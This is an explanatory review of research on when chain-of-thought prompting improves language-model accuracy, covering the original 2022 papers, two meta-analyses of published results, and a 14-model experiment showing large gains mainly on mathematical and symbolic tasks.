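# Which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting: the evidence from large comparisons

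## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how its benefit is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the prompt is the text a user gives it to start from. The technique spread quickly after 2022, first for arithmetic and then for almost any task that seemed to involve reasoning. It makes replies longer, and therefore slower and more expensive, so it is useful to know which tasks it improves.

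The usual illustration comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method. A model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When prompted for the answer alone, the model replied 27. When prompted for reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The first reply is a direct answer, meaning a final answer with no written reasoning before it. The written steps in the second reply are a chain of thought.

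### Prompts with and without examples

One of the two common ways to obtain a chain of thought is a few-shot prompt, which places a handful of examples before the real question. Each example contains a question and its answer, and the experimenter adds the steps in between to elicit reasoning rather than a direct answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for most of their arithmetic tests.

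A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, only the question and perhaps an instruction. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence, "Let's think step by step", is enough to make a large model reason in writing. The wording strongly affected accuracy on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, which was 78.7 percent with that sentence, 57.5 percent with "Let's think", and 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no instruction.

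### The gain

The benefit of chain of thought on a task is a subtraction, with the same model and the same questions on both sides:

gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy with direct answers

Suppose a model answers 50 questions. It gets 20 right with direct answers (40 percent) and 32 right with chain of thought (64 percent). The net gain is 64 − 40 = 24 percentage points. The 32 correct answers might include only 17 of the original 20, which would mean that 15 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 changed from right to wrong.

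Accuracy depends on answer extraction, the rule or program that finds the final answer in a model's reply for scoring. In a few-shot prompt, the examples can all end with "The answer is", and the program looks for that phrase in the reply. Zero-shot replies have no fixed ending, so Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice. They took the reasoning from the first reply, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and let the model continue. Their program kept the first number that followed, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

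Such details can decide the result. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues found that direct answers scored 12.7 percent when the closing phrase was fitted to the answer format and 54.3 percent when it was "The answer is". Chain of thought scored 54.8 and 52.3 percent respectively, a gain of 42.1 points with the first phrase and a loss of 2.0 with the second. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the 12.7 percent is most likely due to replies that the scoring program could not read and has very little to do with reasoning.

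The direct answers can also be misleading, because a model may write out its reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. The experimenter can rely on the model to follow the prompt (a requested baseline) or write the opening of the answer and stop the model a few words later (a forced baseline).

### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Nine of them appear again and again:

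- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021).
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, psychology and college mathematics among them, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
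- MMLU-Pro: a harder successor to MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four and more questions that need reasoning, from *MMLU-Pro* (2024).
- BIG-Bench Hard: 23 varied tasks on which no model of the time had beaten the average human rater, with 6,511 questions by the count in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).
- CommonsenseQA: 12,247 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, which crowd workers wrote for Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018).
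- StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions that leave the reader to work out the necessary steps, such as whether a pear would sink in water, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021).
- MuSR: 756 questions about long stories (murder mysteries, misplaced objects, team assignments), from Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*.
- GPQA: 448 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts score 65 percent and skilled non-experts with web access 34, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

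Some of these benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) noted when they built a replacement, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

### Three papers from 2022

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on arithmetic, commonsense questions and two toy symbolic tasks, all with few-shot prompts. In their best-known result, chain of thought raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 39.0 points, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It gained 9.2 points on StrategyQA and 1.8 on CommonsenseQA. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, did worse on CommonsenseQA with chain of thought than without it, by 6.0 and 4.4 points. On one-step arithmetic, PaLM scored 94.1 percent with and without chain of thought. Most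 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost accuracy because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

So the benefit was uneven from the start, but Wei and colleagues described the method broadly, as potentially applicable "to any task that humans can solve via language". In an appendix, they suggested that chain of thought helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and larger models do little better than smaller ones on the task with ordinary prompts.

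Kojima and colleagues then removed the worked examples and tested their single sentence on 12 datasets, mostly with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, the multi-step arithmetic set, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, but fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. They argued that the written reasoning was often sensible even where the score did not improve. In one of their own examples, though, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly chose "child's room" when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house".

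Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues created BIG-Bench Hard to test whether chain of thought could help on tasks where models had done poorly when answering directly. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), which reworked the data, they started with over 200 tasks and dropped those with too few examples, no human scores or awkward scoring, and then those on which the best model already beat the average human rater. They wrote three worked examples for each of the remaining 23 tasks. Codex outperformed the other models with chain of thought, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that large improvements on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, drove its high average. Improvements on the natural-language tasks were mediocre, and some scores fell.

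The average results became better known than the breakdowns by task. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, strong results on the hardest tasks available led many people to conclude that chain-of-thought prompts unlock human-like reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) described a view they thought was common among readers of the literature, that chain of thought beats direct answers on nearly all kinds of reasoning problems. They disputed this view, partly because the pooled results of 110 papers show large gains mainly in mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation. They also pointed out that researchers test many "reasoning" methods only on mathematics, which makes it easy to mistake a result about mathematics for one about reasoning in general.

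### Why written steps can help

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute per token. But each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so earlier text can serve as working memory. If the model writes "23 − 20 = 3", for example, it can use the 3 in the next step.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, the number of computations that a transformer, the network design behind these models, can do one after another is limited by its depth (its number of layers). Writing T steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve, provided its internal representations grow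 slowly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on four problems. Modular addition, which can be done in parallel, needed little depth and no written steps. The other three, which include keeping track of a long series of reorderings, are believed to be inherently serial. On these, models without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed, while shallow models with one succeeded.

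*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys related proofs that share a mechanism, in which the written tokens store the state and tape of a simulated Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input length.

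These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, and training may not find those parameters. Wei and colleagues ran two relevant checks on a trained model, Google's LaMDA, which scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3 percent with chain of thought. It scored 6.4 percent when the prompt made it write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, so extra tokens alone did not help. It scored 6.1 percent when the reasoning came after the answer. Both results fit the idea that chain of thought acts as working memory, which must hold something useful before the model answers.

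The worked examples in a prompt can contain faulty logic with little effect on performance. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples for BIG-Bench Hard so that the logic was nonsense but the answers stayed right, and Codex still did nearly as well as with valid examples. They also found logical errors in at least three of the original prompts. The examples seem mostly to show the model what form to write in.

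If chain of thought helps mainly by providing working memory, it should help on tasks with intermediate results worth writing down and make little difference on other tasks.

### From symbolic to non-symbolic tasks

Most of the later evidence relies on a similar distinction, between symbolic and non-symbolic problems. Sprague and colleagues count a problem as symbolic if it maps naturally onto an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic, logic or a programming language. The plainest case is "12 × 4", which is already a formal expression that a calculator can evaluate.

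CommonsenseQA, by contrast, includes a question about where on a river you can fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall. You could try to derive it from a physical simulation or a set of logical axioms, but people would choose different ones, and someone who knows what a waterfall is has no intermediate result to write down.

The murder mysteries in MuSR fall in between. Each follows a strict rule that the murderer is the suspect who has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The program that generates the puzzles gives the guilty suspect all three and the innocent one only two, plus a suspicious detail that proves nothing. The rule is easy to apply once the facts are known, but they are scattered through a story of about 1,000 words, and the reader has to infer them from ordinary knowledge of how people behave. A filter keeps the word "motive" out of the clues. Sprague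 and colleagues call such a task semi-symbolic. They classify MuSR as a whole as soft reasoning, which is reasoning in ordinary language that goes beyond simple inference but has no agreed formal system.

These labels apply to whole benchmarks, which is sometimes crude. MMLU counts as knowledge although it includes college mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard counts as symbolic although some of its tasks test understanding of everyday language.

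### Reasoning models and reliance

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer, without being prompted to. Users can switch the reasoning off in some of these models, which provides another way to compare answers with and without it.

The gain is how much higher a model's accuracy is with written reasoning than without it, while reliance is how much its final answer would change if that reasoning were cut short, altered or removed. The two can differ because a model's answer might be determined early, before it writes the steps that lead to it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the type of task predicts reliance as well as gain.

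## Pooling the published results of 110 papers

By 2024, researchers had compared chain of thought with direct answers more than a thousand times, often in papers about something else. Sprague and colleagues pooled these comparisons in a meta-analysis and sorted them by type of task to see whether the benefit extended beyond mathematics and logic. Their study remains the main evidence from the published literature.

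### From 4,642 papers to 1,218 comparisons

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024. About half came from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the rest from EACL and NAACL, the European and North American computational linguistics conferences, and their workshops. They kept the 516 papers that used "CoT", "chain of thought" or "chain-of-thought" at least twice. This filter would miss papers that use another name for the technique, such as "scratchpad", but they considered the 516 a representative sample.

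They then searched the 516 papers by hand for experiments that ran the same model on the same dataset with and without a chain of thought, even if that comparison was not the point of the paper. Including such papers probably makes the sample less biased, because researchers who use chain of thought only as a baseline for their own method have little reason to make it look good.

The analysis left out models that process images as well as text, models fine-tuned on chains of thought, and systems that use external tools such as a calculator. It also left out methods that call the model several times per question, such as self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Scores had to be on a scale from 0 to 100, which ruled out, for example, ratings from 1 to 5.

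Many papers tried several prompts. For these, Sprague and colleagues compared the best chain-of-thought result with the best direct-answer result, whether the prompts were zero-shot or few-shot. This prevents a badly worded prompt from deciding the comparison, but noise can give a small advantage to whichever method was tried with more prompts. Suppose a paper tries four chain-of-thought prompts and one direct prompt, all equally good, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the four will then beat the direct prompt by about 2 points on average.

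In the end, 110 papers met the criteria, 35 from ICLR and 75 from the other two conferences. They contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

### Fourteen kinds of task

Sprague and colleagues sorted the comparisons into 14 categories using each task's description, and sometimes example questions, without considering the models' scores. Anyone who used the scores might be tempted to call a task "symbolic" after seeing a large gain.

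Three categories cover most of the symbolic tasks. The "symbolic and algorithmic" category contains tasks that a program could solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. Mathematics covers problems from grade-school to advanced level, including physics questions. Logical reasoning covers deduction, logic puzzles, induction and analogy, the last two of which are harder to express in an agreed formal system.

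The other categories include commonsense reasoning, encyclopedic knowledge, text classification, entailment (whether one text follows from another) and multi-hop questions, which chain several facts together. For example, a multi-hop question might ask for the capital of the home country of the scientist who discovered penicillin. A category for mixed datasets includes BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

Another team could reasonably have put some tasks in different categories, which would have shifted the averages somewhat. For example, writing code counts as text generation, along with translation and dialogue, even though code is a formal language. Working out the result of a database query does not count as generation, because a program can do it.

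### The average gains

The largest average gains were 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Average performance across these three categories together rose 11.4 points, from 45.5 with direct answers to 56.9 with chain of thought, but across all the other categories it rose only 0.7 points, from 56.1 to 56.8. Limited room for improvement is unlikely to fully explain the smaller gain, since the other categories averaged only 56.1 with direct answers.

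Classification, entailment, commonsense, encyclopedic knowledge and multi-hop questions are all in the group that gained 0.7 points on average. Sprague and colleagues give separate averages only for the top three categories, but a later study gives figures for most of the rest.

### A larger pool, mostly read by a model

Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, repeated the analysis with a language model doing most of the reading. Their program scanned more than 300,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 and extracted 18,127 results from 1,737 of them. This took a day and cost less than 500 dollars. They estimated that experts would have needed about 350 hours for the extraction alone. The results cover only four commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro), and about 94 percent are for the two GPT models.

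To measure the gain, Park and colleagues paired results from the same table that had the same model, dataset, metric and number of worked examples. A person decided from the recorded name of each prompt whether it asked for a chain of thought or a direct answer. A language model then sorted the tasks into the categories used by Sprague and colleagues. The table below gives the average gains in percentage points, for all papers and for the peer-reviewed ones alone.

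| Category | Typical tasks | All papers | Peer-reviewed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | School to advanced mathematics, physics | 14.61 | 13.53 |
| Symbolic and algorithmic | Sorting words, finding shortest paths | 8.85 | 9.13 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 5.41 | 5.61 |
| Generation | Translation, dialogue, code | 4.24 | 1.92 |
| Spatial and temporal reasoning | Navigation, order of events | 3.03 | 2.07 |
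| Questions about a given context | Reading comprehension, tables | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| Logical reasoning | Deduction, analogy, puzzles | 2.39 | 1.18 |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | Expert-level facts | 2.18 | 3.31 |
| Multi-hop questions | Several facts in a chain | 2.05 | 1.21 |
| Text classification | Topic, sentiment, hate speech | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Entailment | Inference between texts, fact checking | 0.81 | 0.93 |

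Mathematics and symbolic tasks again gained the most, and they are the only categories whose gains were statistically significant in both the full set of papers and the peer-reviewed set, after a correction for the number of tests. Multi-hop questions and questions about a given context gained 2 to 2.5 points, but the evidence for these gains is weaker because they were significant only in the full set. Classification and entailment gained about a point or less, which is not distinguishable from zero.

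Logical reasoning gained only 2.39 points, compared with 6.9 in the first meta-analysis, and the gain was not significant. Commonsense reasoning gained more than twice as much, but that average was not significant either. The two logic results may differ for several reasons. The studies cover different models, and GPT-4 may already have written out some reasoning when asked for a direct answer. A language model assigned the categories in the second study, and logical reasoning is a mixed category. Neither logic figure deserves much weight on its own. The two mathematics results agree more closely, at about 2 points apart.

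Most gains in the database were small. The median across all kinds of task was 1.3 points with zero-shot prompts and 0.9 with few-shot prompts, and at least a quarter of the comparisons showed a loss. Park and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they put all reasoning tasks into one broad category, but they did see one when they separated symbolic tasks from the rest.

Of the datasets on which chain of thought lowered the score, about 32 percent involved expert knowledge, and 21 percent involved faithfulness to a source or to the facts. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common such tasks are among the datasets where it raised the score. If a third of all the datasets require expert knowledge, we would expect a third of the losses to involve it too.

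Two checkers compared 40 of the extracted records with the original papers. The scores were recorded correctly in 98.8 percent of cases, but the prompting method, on which the comparison depends, was recorded correctly in only 86.3 percent. If the program confused chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones at random, the measured gains would be too small. The two meta-analyses also probably share many papers, since papers from the 2024 conferences fall within the period that Park and colleagues searched. Their agreement on mathematics shows that the result does not depend on who extracted the numbers, but it is not fully independent evidence.

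Later surveys tend to restate the original finding. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes the meta-analysis as covering over 100 papers and 20 datasets. Sprague and colleagues used the 20 datasets in their own experiments, and the published papers cover 264 datasets.

### The exceptions

Sprague and colleagues also picked out the ten largest exceptions, papers that reported large gains on tasks outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. They argued that many of these tasks contain some symbolic reasoning. They name nine tasks or datasets in their discussion, and the argument is more convincing for some than for others.

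The argument is most convincing for BIG-Bench Hard, which had the largest gain of all. Sprague and colleagues point out that most of its problems require algorithmic, arithmetic or logical reasoning. Two of the other exceptions come from the same family of benchmarks. One, Navigate, is a spatial task that a model can solve by counting the steps taken in each direction. In the other, the model has to deduce when certain events could have happened. All three fit the argument well, but they are too closely related to count as separate confirmations.

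The moral scenarios in MMLU are harder to classify. Each question asks for two independent judgements at once, which Sprague and colleagues describe as essentially a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. Writing down the first judgement before making the second could well help. But there is no agreed formal system for the moral judgements themselves. And if combining two answers is enough to make a task symbolic, multi-hop questions should count as symbolic too, yet they gained only about 2 points in the larger database.

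The legal exception is a set of questions about arguments in civil procedure. Sprague and colleagues say it requires "substantial reasoning ability", but it is not symbolic by their definition. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the value of chain of thought in legal reasoning as unclear, so a large gain on one legal dataset may not extend to others.

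Sprague and colleagues accept that the remaining four follow the trend less clearly:

- ScienceQA contains multiple-choice questions from the natural and social sciences. Without a breakdown by subject, it is impossible to tell whether the gain came from questions that involve calculation.
- A dialogue evaluation task asks models to judge the quality of conversations. The dataset is proprietary, and two papers on a similar task, essay scoring, found no improvement.
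- CommitmentBank tests whether a speaker is committed to the truth of something mentioned in a sentence.
- The last task asks models to state how confident they are in their answers.

On a strict reading, symbolic reasoning explains three of the nine exceptions well and a fourth in part. Looking for hidden symbolic reasoning only in tasks with large gains is also one-sided. A fairer test would examine the tasks with small gains just as closely, to see how many have a symbolic part that made no difference. Sprague and colleagues kept the exceptions in their original categories when they calculated the averages, so the averages do not depend on whether symbolic reasoning explains the exceptions.

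### How far to trust the averages

The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The papers average about 11 comparisons each, and those from the same paper usually share prompts, models and scoring code. A scoring program that misreads direct answers, for instance, can inflate every gain in a paper. Sprague and colleagues partly dealt with this by also plotting one average per paper in each category. But different papers often use the same models and datasets, so even these averages are not fully independent.

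How the results are averaged can make a large difference. For example, one paper might have 40 comparisons with a mean gain of 20 points, and another might have 2 comparisons with no gain. The average gain is then about 19 points if every comparison counts equally and 10 if every paper does.

The meta-analysis also did not weight results by their precision, so a score on 100 questions could count as much as one on 10,000. If accuracy is near 50 percent and errors are independent, the standard error of a gain is about 7 points for 100 questions and 0.7 for 10,000. It is usually smaller in practice because both prompts are tested on the same questions, but small datasets still add a lot of noise. Medical researchers usually handle this with a random-effects model, which gives precise results more weight and allows the true effect to differ between studies. *The performance of ChatGPT and other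 large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis of 41 articles on biomedical exam questions, pooled accuracy this way and found that the model version explained 56 percent of the variance.

Differences between models could affect the comparison of categories too. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation of eight prompting techniques, reports both raw and matched averages for a similar reason. The raw averages use every available combination of model and dataset, so a technique looks better if it happened to run on stronger models. The matched averages use only the combinations that all eight techniques share. Sprague and colleagues matched the two sides of each comparison but could not match the categories with one another. If researchers tended to test mathematics on large models and classification on small ones, part of the difference between those categories would come from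 the models. This is a realistic concern because Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that most small models lost accuracy with chain of thought.

Another limitation is that all the papers come from one year of three conferences, so most of the models date from 2023 or earlier. Sprague and colleagues acknowledged that the literature left open how the newest models behave, so they ran 14 models themselves. The published baselines can also make the gain from chain-of-thought look smaller than it is if the model reasons in its direct answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only 4 of 20 published comparisons prevented this.

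These problems make the exact figures uncertain, especially the 6.9 points for logic and the ranking of categories with small gains. They are less likely to explain the difference between 11.4 and 0.7 points, because they would have to favour symbolic tasks consistently across many papers, most of which were not written to show that chain of thought works better on such tasks.

### Matching the computing cost

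Sprague and colleagues did not consider the 0.7-point gain evidence that chain of thought is better, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. They argued that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining the model's direct answers to several different prompts. Their meta-analysis did not include such a test. They excluded self-consistency partly because it uses more computation than a direct answer, but every chain of thought they kept also does, to a lesser degree.

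Chain-of-thought responses can be much longer than direct answers. In the paper's own runs on CommonsenseQA, direct answers began within 27 characters on average for every model, while answers after a chain of thought began after 165 to 1,237 characters. The cost rises by a smaller factor than the length, because the model has to read the question either way. Even so, one long chain of thought would often cost as much as several direct answers.

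Suppose a model has a 56.1 percent chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and three different prompts produce independent answers. The majority answer will be correct 59.1 percent of the time, a gain of 3 points. Real answers from the same model are not independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller, but even a quarter of that gain would exceed 0.7 points.

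Voting is much less likely to match the large gains in mathematics, because it can only pick an answer that the model already gives fairly often. If a model almost always gets a long calculation wrong when it answers directly, asking it more times will mostly produce more wrong answers. If both methods used the same amount of compute, the small gains would therefore be far more likely to disappear than the large ones.

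Someone who cares only about accuracy might accept a much longer reply for an extra 0.7 points, if the gain is real. Someone with a fixed budget would need to compare chain-of-thought with the best other use of the same computation, and the pooled results cannot show which would work better.

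## Running the same models on twenty datasets

Differences between models may explain part of the gap between types of task in the pooled papers. To avoid this problem, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on the same 20 datasets, with and without a chain of thought.

### Models, prompts and scoring

All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024. Six are commercial: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro from Google. The other eight, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 72 billion, are open models, which anyone can download and run. Developers trained all the models to follow instructions, but none is a reasoning model.

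In the main experiment, each model answered every question twice with zero-shot prompts, once after step-by-step reasoning and once directly. For the direct baseline, the prompts asked for an immediate answer. One prompt for CommonsenseQA, for example, told the model to write only the answer and specified the format. To check that the models followed these instructions, Sprague and colleagues recorded where the answer began in each reply. With direct prompts, it began within about 60 characters on average for nearly every model and dataset, which is too little space for a worked solution.

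The models used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. This removes the randomness of sampling, so a second run should give the same answers, but the results still depend on which questions are in the dataset. Sprague and colleagues also tailored the answer extraction to each dataset and model, and adjusted the prompts until no more than about 15 percent of replies were unreadable in any combination, with most rates far lower.

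### Average gains in five categories

The table below gives the average accuracy of the 14 models in percent, and the gain in percentage points.

| Category | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

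Chain-of-thought prompting again helped most on mathematics and symbolic tasks, and this time the choice of models cannot explain the difference, because the same models ran on every dataset. All 14 models gained more on mathematics than on knowledge, soft reasoning or commonsense, and 13 also gained more on symbolic tasks than on those three. The exception was Mistral 7B, a small open model, which gained 3.2 points on symbolic tasks and 3.5 on commonsense.

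The gain on mathematics is more than twice the 12.3 points in the meta-analysis, probably for two reasons. Many of the published results come from older models that were worse at long calculations. Llama 2 7B, the oldest of the 14, gained only 7.9 points. Sprague and colleagues also checked that their direct answers were short, while some published baselines may contain reasoning.

### Differences within the categories

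The gains also vary a lot between datasets in the same category. The next table averages each dataset's gain over the 14 models, using the individual scores that Sprague and colleagues list.

| Category | Dataset | What it tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K | School word problems | 52.2 |
| | GSM8K-Hard | The same problems with larger numbers | 30.6 |
| | MATH | Competition problems | 27.6 |
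| | GPQA | Expert-level science | 0.1 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard | Varied, mostly algorithmic tasks | 15.3 |
| | ContextHub | Formal logic in everyday wording | 10.7 |
| | FOLIO | Whether a conclusion follows from premises | 6.5 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions, ten options | 10.3 |
| | MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 3.2 |
| | ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 2.5 |
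| | ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.8 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR | Puzzles hidden in long stories | 5.2 |
| | BiGGen Bench | Free-form replies to varied requests | 0.8 |
| | LSAT | Law school admission test | 0.3 |
| | MuSiQue | Questions that chain several facts | −1.2 |
| Commonsense | StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 4.3 |
| | WinoGrande | Which noun fits a blank | 2.3 |
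| | PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.1 |
| | CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | −1.3 |
| | SIQA | Social situations | −1.3 |

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B went from 18.5 percent with direct answers to 85.4 with chain of thought. Qwen 2 7B had the largest gain in the experiment, 67.2 points, going from 20.7 to 87.9. The largest gain on MATH was 45.3 points, for GPT-4o mini, from 24.3 to 69.6. (The text of the paper mentions gains of 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but the full table of scores contains these larger ones.) GPQA is less informative, because with either prompt the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Without GPQA, the average mathematical gain would be 36.8 points.

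Most of the datasets are public, so models may have seen some of the questions in training. Memorised answers would tend to raise direct accuracy and shrink the gain from chain-of-thought, which could in principle explain why old commonsense datasets gained so little. But GSM8K, which has also been public since 2021, gained the most, and the newer MuSR gained less than a tenth as much.

Chain of thought helped little on the LSAT's logic puzzles, which seems to conflict with the idea that symbolic tasks benefit most. One puzzle asks for a schedule of student talks that follows a list of rules, such as that George can speak only on Tuesday. A short program could check each option, so the puzzles fit the definition of a symbolic task, although Sprague and colleagues classified the whole LSAT as soft reasoning. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose only from 25.9 to 28.0 percent with chain of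 thought. Guessing among five options would get 20 percent, so the models could barely solve the puzzles with either method. Writing out the steps helps little when a model gets too many of them wrong. Llama 2 7B had the same problem with MATH, where it scored 4.0 percent when answering directly and 4.2 percent with chain of thought.

Some apparent losses are also misleading. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 74.9 to 68.5 percent, the largest drop of any model on that dataset, but its share of unreadable replies rose from 1.1 to 8.6 percent. If those replies were counted as wrong, the model got about 75.7 percent of its readable direct answers right and 74.9 percent of its readable chain-of-thought answers.

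### Testing the small gains

Gains of a few points can easily arise by chance, so Sprague and colleagues tested them for significance. They compared the two prompts for each of the 14 models on each of the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories, for a total of 182 comparisons.

They used a paired bootstrap. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions. A program draws 1,000 questions from it at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gain on this new set from the answers the model has already given. It repeats this thousands of times. If nearly all the new sets show a gain, the original gain probably did not depend on a few lucky questions. The test is paired because each question keeps both of its results, with and without chain of thought.

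If chain of thought had no effect, about 9 of the 182 tests would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Sprague and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to 0.05 / 182, or about 0.00027, and kept the chance of any false positives to about 5 percent.

Of the 182 comparisons, 59 showed a significant improvement, including 26 of the 28 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The two exceptions were most likely those with the smallest gains, Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMLU (0.2 points) and Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro (0.3 points). Both datasets have more than 10,000 questions, enough to distinguish a gain of 3 points from zero. Most of the improvement came from questions that involve mathematics, so these results do not show that chain of thought helps models recall facts.

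Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR. The other 17 significant results came from 126 comparisons across nine datasets, so most models showed no clear improvement on most of these tasks.

StrategyQA is a real exception, because its questions take several steps to answer but have no agreed formal system. Sprague and colleagues were not surprised that chain of thought helped, because the dataset's creators designed it to reward breaking a question into steps. Mainly the models that were worse at answering directly benefited. The seven that scored below 70 percent with direct answers gained 7.7 points on average, and the other seven gained 1.0. Some of the benefit may be due to scoring. Gemma 2 9B gained 7.3 points, but 11.7 percent of its direct answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3 percent with chain of thought.

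MuSR is a small dataset, so a gain might need to be as large as 9 points to pass such a strict test. The six models that passed are probably the six that gained about 8 points or more. Some of the others may also have benefited, but by too little for the test to detect.

The improvement on MuSR came from two of its three parts. Murder mysteries gained about 10 points on average, and GPT-4o rose from 70.8 to 87.6 percent. Object placements gained 8.5 points. In these stories, the model has to work out where a character would look for an object that someone else may have moved without the character seeing. The answer is the last place the character saw it. Both parts are semi-symbolic. The rest of the soft reasoning category, including the third part of MuSR, lost 0.3 points on average.

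### Prompt wording, worked examples and answer format

Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that the wording of the instruction could change accuracy by 60 points. To see whether wording still mattered, Sprague and colleagues tried four common chain-of-thought prompts on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. The differences were small, and no prompt was consistently best. The two results are compatible because the earlier test used an older model and included instructions that discouraged thinking. But the newer test covered only one model and did not vary the wording of the direct prompts, which could also affect the gain from chain-of-thought.

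Few-shot prompts made little difference to which datasets benefited from chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues tried them on ten of the models, with one to eight worked examples depending on the dataset. Across those models, the average gain on GSM8K was 55.3 points with zero-shot prompts and 54.9 with few-shot prompts. On CommonsenseQA, there was an average loss of 1.7 points with zero-shot prompts and a gain of 0.8 with few-shot prompts.

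In some cases the examples mainly made the answers easier to read. On GSM8K, they raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with chain of thought from 85.6 to 96.1 percent, while the share of unreadable replies fell from 10.5 to 0.1 percent. The two changes are almost the same size, so the model may have reasoned just as well without the examples.

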